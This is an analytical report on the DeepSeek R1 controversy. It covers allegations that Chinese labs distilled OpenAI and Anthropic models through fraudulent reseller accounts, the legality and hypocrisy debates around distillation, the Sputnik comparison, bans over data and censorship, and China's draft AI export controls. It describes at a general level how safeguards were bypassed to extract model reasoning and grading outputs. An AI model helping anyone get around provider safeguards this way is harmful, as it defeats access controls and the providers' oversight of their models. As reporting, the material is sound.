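Chinese laboratories can get around American restrictions through distillation as well as smuggling. If DeepSeek built R1 mainly by distilling American models, R1 is poor evidence that Chinese engineers had caught up. Critics of US policy were unsympathetic to the accusation of copying. The British magazine Prospect called it "a bit rich" and took the episode as proof of the weaknesses of nationalism as an economic policy.

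### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times there was evidence that DeepSeek may have distilled its models. OpenAI said distillation would break its terms of service and violate its intellectual property, according to The Irish Times (2025). Futurism noted that OpenAI gave the Financial Times no further details. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but he did not produce any. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed accounts they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in the autumn of 2024, shortly before DeepSeek released V3 and R1.

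OpenAI later told the House of Representatives' committee on China, for the committee's April 2025 report, that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. In a memo to the committee dated 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of disguising its access to their models.

Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and said the three had gained access through resellers. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

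According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude in three ways. It had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which turns each answer into a worked example for training. It had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which helps train a model on tasks where no program can check the result. It also asked for harmless-sounding replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

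Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, but outsiders can't check this because it did not publish the records. It also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, and it used its findings to argue for them. Still, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all described similar behaviour on their own services, so DeepSeek's staff probably did distil American models to some extent.

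### How much of R1 copying could explain

Currier (2025), in *OpenAI says DeepSeek ‘inappropriately’ copied ChatGPT*, quotes an article from The Conversation, which reported that DeepSeek had not responded to OpenAI. DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, in material published with the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. The company said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. V3, the model underneath R1, had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek conceded that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 might have picked up some of those models' abilities indirectly.

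That would explain why V3 often introduced itself as ChatGPT, as users noticed in December 2024. Deliberate distillation would explain it equally well.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose more than fourfold during trial-and-error training, which is the strongest evidence that copying does not explain R1's reasoning. Any OpenAI text in V3's training data was already there before this training began, so it cannot explain the rise by itself. It may still have helped, because a base model trained on many worked solutions will get more problems right at the start, which gives the later training more correct answers to reinforce.

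These are DeepSeek's own figures, but other laboratories have since used similar training to improve other models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face, told *Nature* that these replications suggested DeepSeek's method did not need OpenAI's examples, though he could not be sure that DeepSeek had used none. OpenAI had also made copying harder by showing o1's users only a summary of the model's reasoning, though it claimed that DeepSeek employees extracted reasoning anyway.

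Anthropic did not mention R1, so its figures cannot settle the matter. They are also hard to interpret for DeepSeek's later models. If the 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of the text that V3 trained on. But a small amount of the right data can improve a model substantially. In early 2025 a team led from Stanford trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model, and its AIME score rose from about 27% to 50%.

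Anthropic claimed that the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It did not measure how much any Chinese model had improved as a result, so the claim goes beyond its evidence. Most likely, American models' answers gave DeepSeek some help with R1, but DeepSeek's own training produced most of the model's reasoning ability.

### Whether distillation is illegal

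Anthropic itself calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", since laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions.

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, so a customer who does so breaks a contract. OpenAI's claim about intellectual property is weaker, because US copyright law protects only works with a human author and the terms give customers whatever rights OpenAI has in the output.

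Trade-secret law might offer more protection. In 2020 a US appeals court held that scraping millions of insurance quotes from a rival's website could amount to misappropriating a trade secret, even though each quote was public. Similar reasoning might apply to a model's answers, which anyone can buy. Using false identities to open accounts could also support a claim of fraud. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is clearly a breach of contract, but whether it is also illegal may depend on how the copier got access. Either way, an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in Hangzhou.

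### The charge of hypocrisy

OpenAI trained its models on text that other people wrote, mostly without asking them, and many authors and newspapers have sued it. The technology critic Ed Zitron, quoted by Futurism, called OpenAI "the company built on stealing literally the entire internet". Chandran Nair, who runs a think tank in Hong Kong, wrote in *The AI that Silicon Valley fears*, published in Pearls and Irritations, that the Western accusations against DeepSeek, "if not entirely baseless", reeked of hypocrisy.

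In a court filing quoted by Startup Daily, OpenAI argued that using copyrighted material is lawful when the process results in "new, different, and innovative products". This is awkward for OpenAI because DeepSeek could describe R1 in the same words. OpenAI's best reply is that DeepSeek's staff would have had to accept its terms to use its models, whereas many writers whose work OpenAI collected had no contract with it. This difference is real but narrow, because some of the websites involved also had terms against copying.

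In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled in a case against Anthropic that training Claude on books was fair use but building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. If courts treat distillation similarly, the false accounts will be a bigger legal problem for Chinese laboratories than the training.

OpenAI's own use of other people's work without permission weakens its claim to sympathy, and perhaps its legal position. It does not affect whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models or how much that helped R1. Nair's phrase "if not entirely baseless" leaves open whether the accusation is true.

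### The Sputnik comparison

According to Fortune (2025), the technology investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post the day before Nvidia's shares fell. Malik (2025) replied in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* that the analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. His column in the Observer ran under a headline claiming that the "tech bros" feared DeepSeek because it had stripped AI of its mystique. RUSI more cautiously treated the comparison as one that later investment could confirm or refute.

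The comparison with Sputnik describes the technology poorly. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit before the United States did, using a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents, and it kept the rocket secret. DeepSeek was following OpenAI, and it published its method.

The Sputnik comparison works better for the American reaction. After Sputnik, the US founded NASA and put federal money into science teaching. DeepSeek prompted nothing so large, but it helped change American attitudes to open models. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI plan called for more of them, and in August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. A year after the episode, in *DeepSought*, Siegler (2026) called it a Sputnik moment "that sputtered", but also a useful lesson for the industry.

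In early 2025, Chinese state media were themselves calling DeepSeek "the Sputnik moment for AI", according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that monitors foreign governments' messaging. By July 2026, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) attributed the label to Western analysts with a "Cold War mentality". State media had gone from boasting of catching up with the US to complaining of American hostility, but in both cases they treated a private company's product as a national achievement.

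### Bans on DeepSeek

Australia ordered its public servants to delete DeepSeek from government devices in early February 2025, as Monash Lens' *DeepSeek’s AI* (2025) reported. The US Navy had already told its personnel not to use it. Italy's privacy regulator moved to block the chatbot for the general public because DeepSeek had not explained satisfactorily how it handled Italians' data.

The concern about data is well founded. DeepSeek's chatbot policy says the company collects what users type and upload, stores personal data in China and may disclose it to the Chinese authorities, according to a Guardian article by Phillip Inman summarised in *Why nations need to be wary of China's cheap AI* (2026). In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, without users' consent. None of this proves that Chinese intelligence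 agencies have read anyone's conversations, but a government doesn't need such proof to decide whether officials may paste documents into a chatbot.

The risk comes from the chatbot, which runs on DeepSeek's servers. A company that runs the open weights on its own machines sends DeepSeek no data, which is why the Lowy Institute thought independent copies could ease some of the concern. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* does not make this distinction when it warns that every question put to DeepSeek helps train Chinese AI.

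Censorship is harder to escape, because DeepSeek trained some of it into the weights. The Estonian service found that DeepSeek concealed important information and inserted Chinese propaganda when asked about Estonia's security. Weber (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, feared that China would use such models to make repression cheaper at home and then export the result. Users abroad seem less worried. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, had predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT's level, but ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes how R1 upset such expectations. Open weights also let others undo some of the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

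Some Australians thought the alarm had little to do with security. *Is an ‘antisemitic’ CCP DeepSeeking Aussie data?* (Pearls and Irritations, 2025) complained that investors had treated DeepSeek as a business story while Australian newspapers called it a sinister threat.

Australia's ban is a weak example of disguised protectionism. It covered only government devices, leaving businesses and the public free to use DeepSeek, and Australia had no comparable company to protect. The suspicion of protectionism fits other proposals better. Inman wanted Britain to reject cheap Chinese AI partly because it would "hollow out industry", and to support British and European suppliers instead. The House chairmen who called Chinese open-weight models a security risk in November 2026 also wanted to build up American ones. Inman and the chairmen were all open about their commercial aim, which is hard for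 a techno-nationalist to separate from security.

It is more useful to ask whether a restriction fits the danger its supporters describe. If the concern is that data might go to China, it makes sense to keep officials' documents off servers there, but not to ban a model that runs on an American server. Fear of hidden flaws in the model could still justify testing it before use.

### China's own export controls

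The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of internet-policy researchers, accused Washington of dreaming of a "tech nationalism" that would give it control over the global digital economy. It cited efforts by both the Biden and Trump administrations to hold back China's digital development through export controls, limits on investment and attempts to push Chinese companies out.

On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing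 for future open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

Much of the complaint against Washington also applies to Beijing. Both governments treat advanced AI as a national asset, claim the right to decide which foreigners may have it, and justify this partly by the danger of misuse. China also restricts its home market. Since 2023 it has required companies to get official approval before launching a public AI product, and in 2025 it discouraged Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's H20 chip.

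The American rules are more severe than China's draft. They have denied Chinese companies the best chips since 2022, while the draft would still let foreigners use DeepSeek's chatbot and keep the models they have already downloaded. The draft matters more for DeepSeek's future models, because even with simplified licensing the Chinese government could delay or refuse permission to release them.
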